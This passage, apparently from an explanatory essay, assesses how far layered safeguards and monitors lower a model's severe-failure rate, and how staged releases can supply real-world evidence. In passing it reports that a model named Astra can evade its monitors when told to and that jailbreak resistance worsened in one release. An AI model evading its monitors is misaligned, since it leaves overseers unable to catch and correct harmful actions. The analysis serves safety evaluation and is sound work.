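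This argument is reasonable, and it means AISI's 29.2% isn't a forecast for the public product, which has safeguards the test left out. But the benefit of those safeguards depends on how much each layer catches. If Astra takes a severe action in 0.063% of tasks, a monitor that stops 90% of those actions in time lowers the rate to 0.0063%, and one that stops half lowers it to 0.031%. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, so a catch rate measured on an older model may be too high.

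The layers also share a weakness. OpenAI used a monitor to count failures in the Codex simulation, and it uses a similar system to catch them after release. Misbehaviour that this monitor can't detect would be missing from the test results and also go uncaught after release. To find it, OpenAI would need a different method, such as having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

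Developers can also adjust a layer when a test goes badly. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) had got worse, so it changed when the models refuse high-risk requests. According to thezvi's commentary, this partly solved the problem. Such a fix creates a new configuration, which needs its own test on fresh prompts.

A staged release can provide trials that no laboratory test can, because the requests come from people who are using the model rather than testing it. Suppose a developer gives a model to a small group of customers and finds no severe failures in their first 100,000 conversations. If the monitor catches 90% of such failures and the conversations are independent, the 95% upper limit on the severe failure rate is about 1 in 30,000 conversations. The developer still needs to set in advance how many failures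 would stop the wider release. The first customers may also be unusually trustworthy, in which case the developer will learn little from them about what attackers can do once anyone can sign up.
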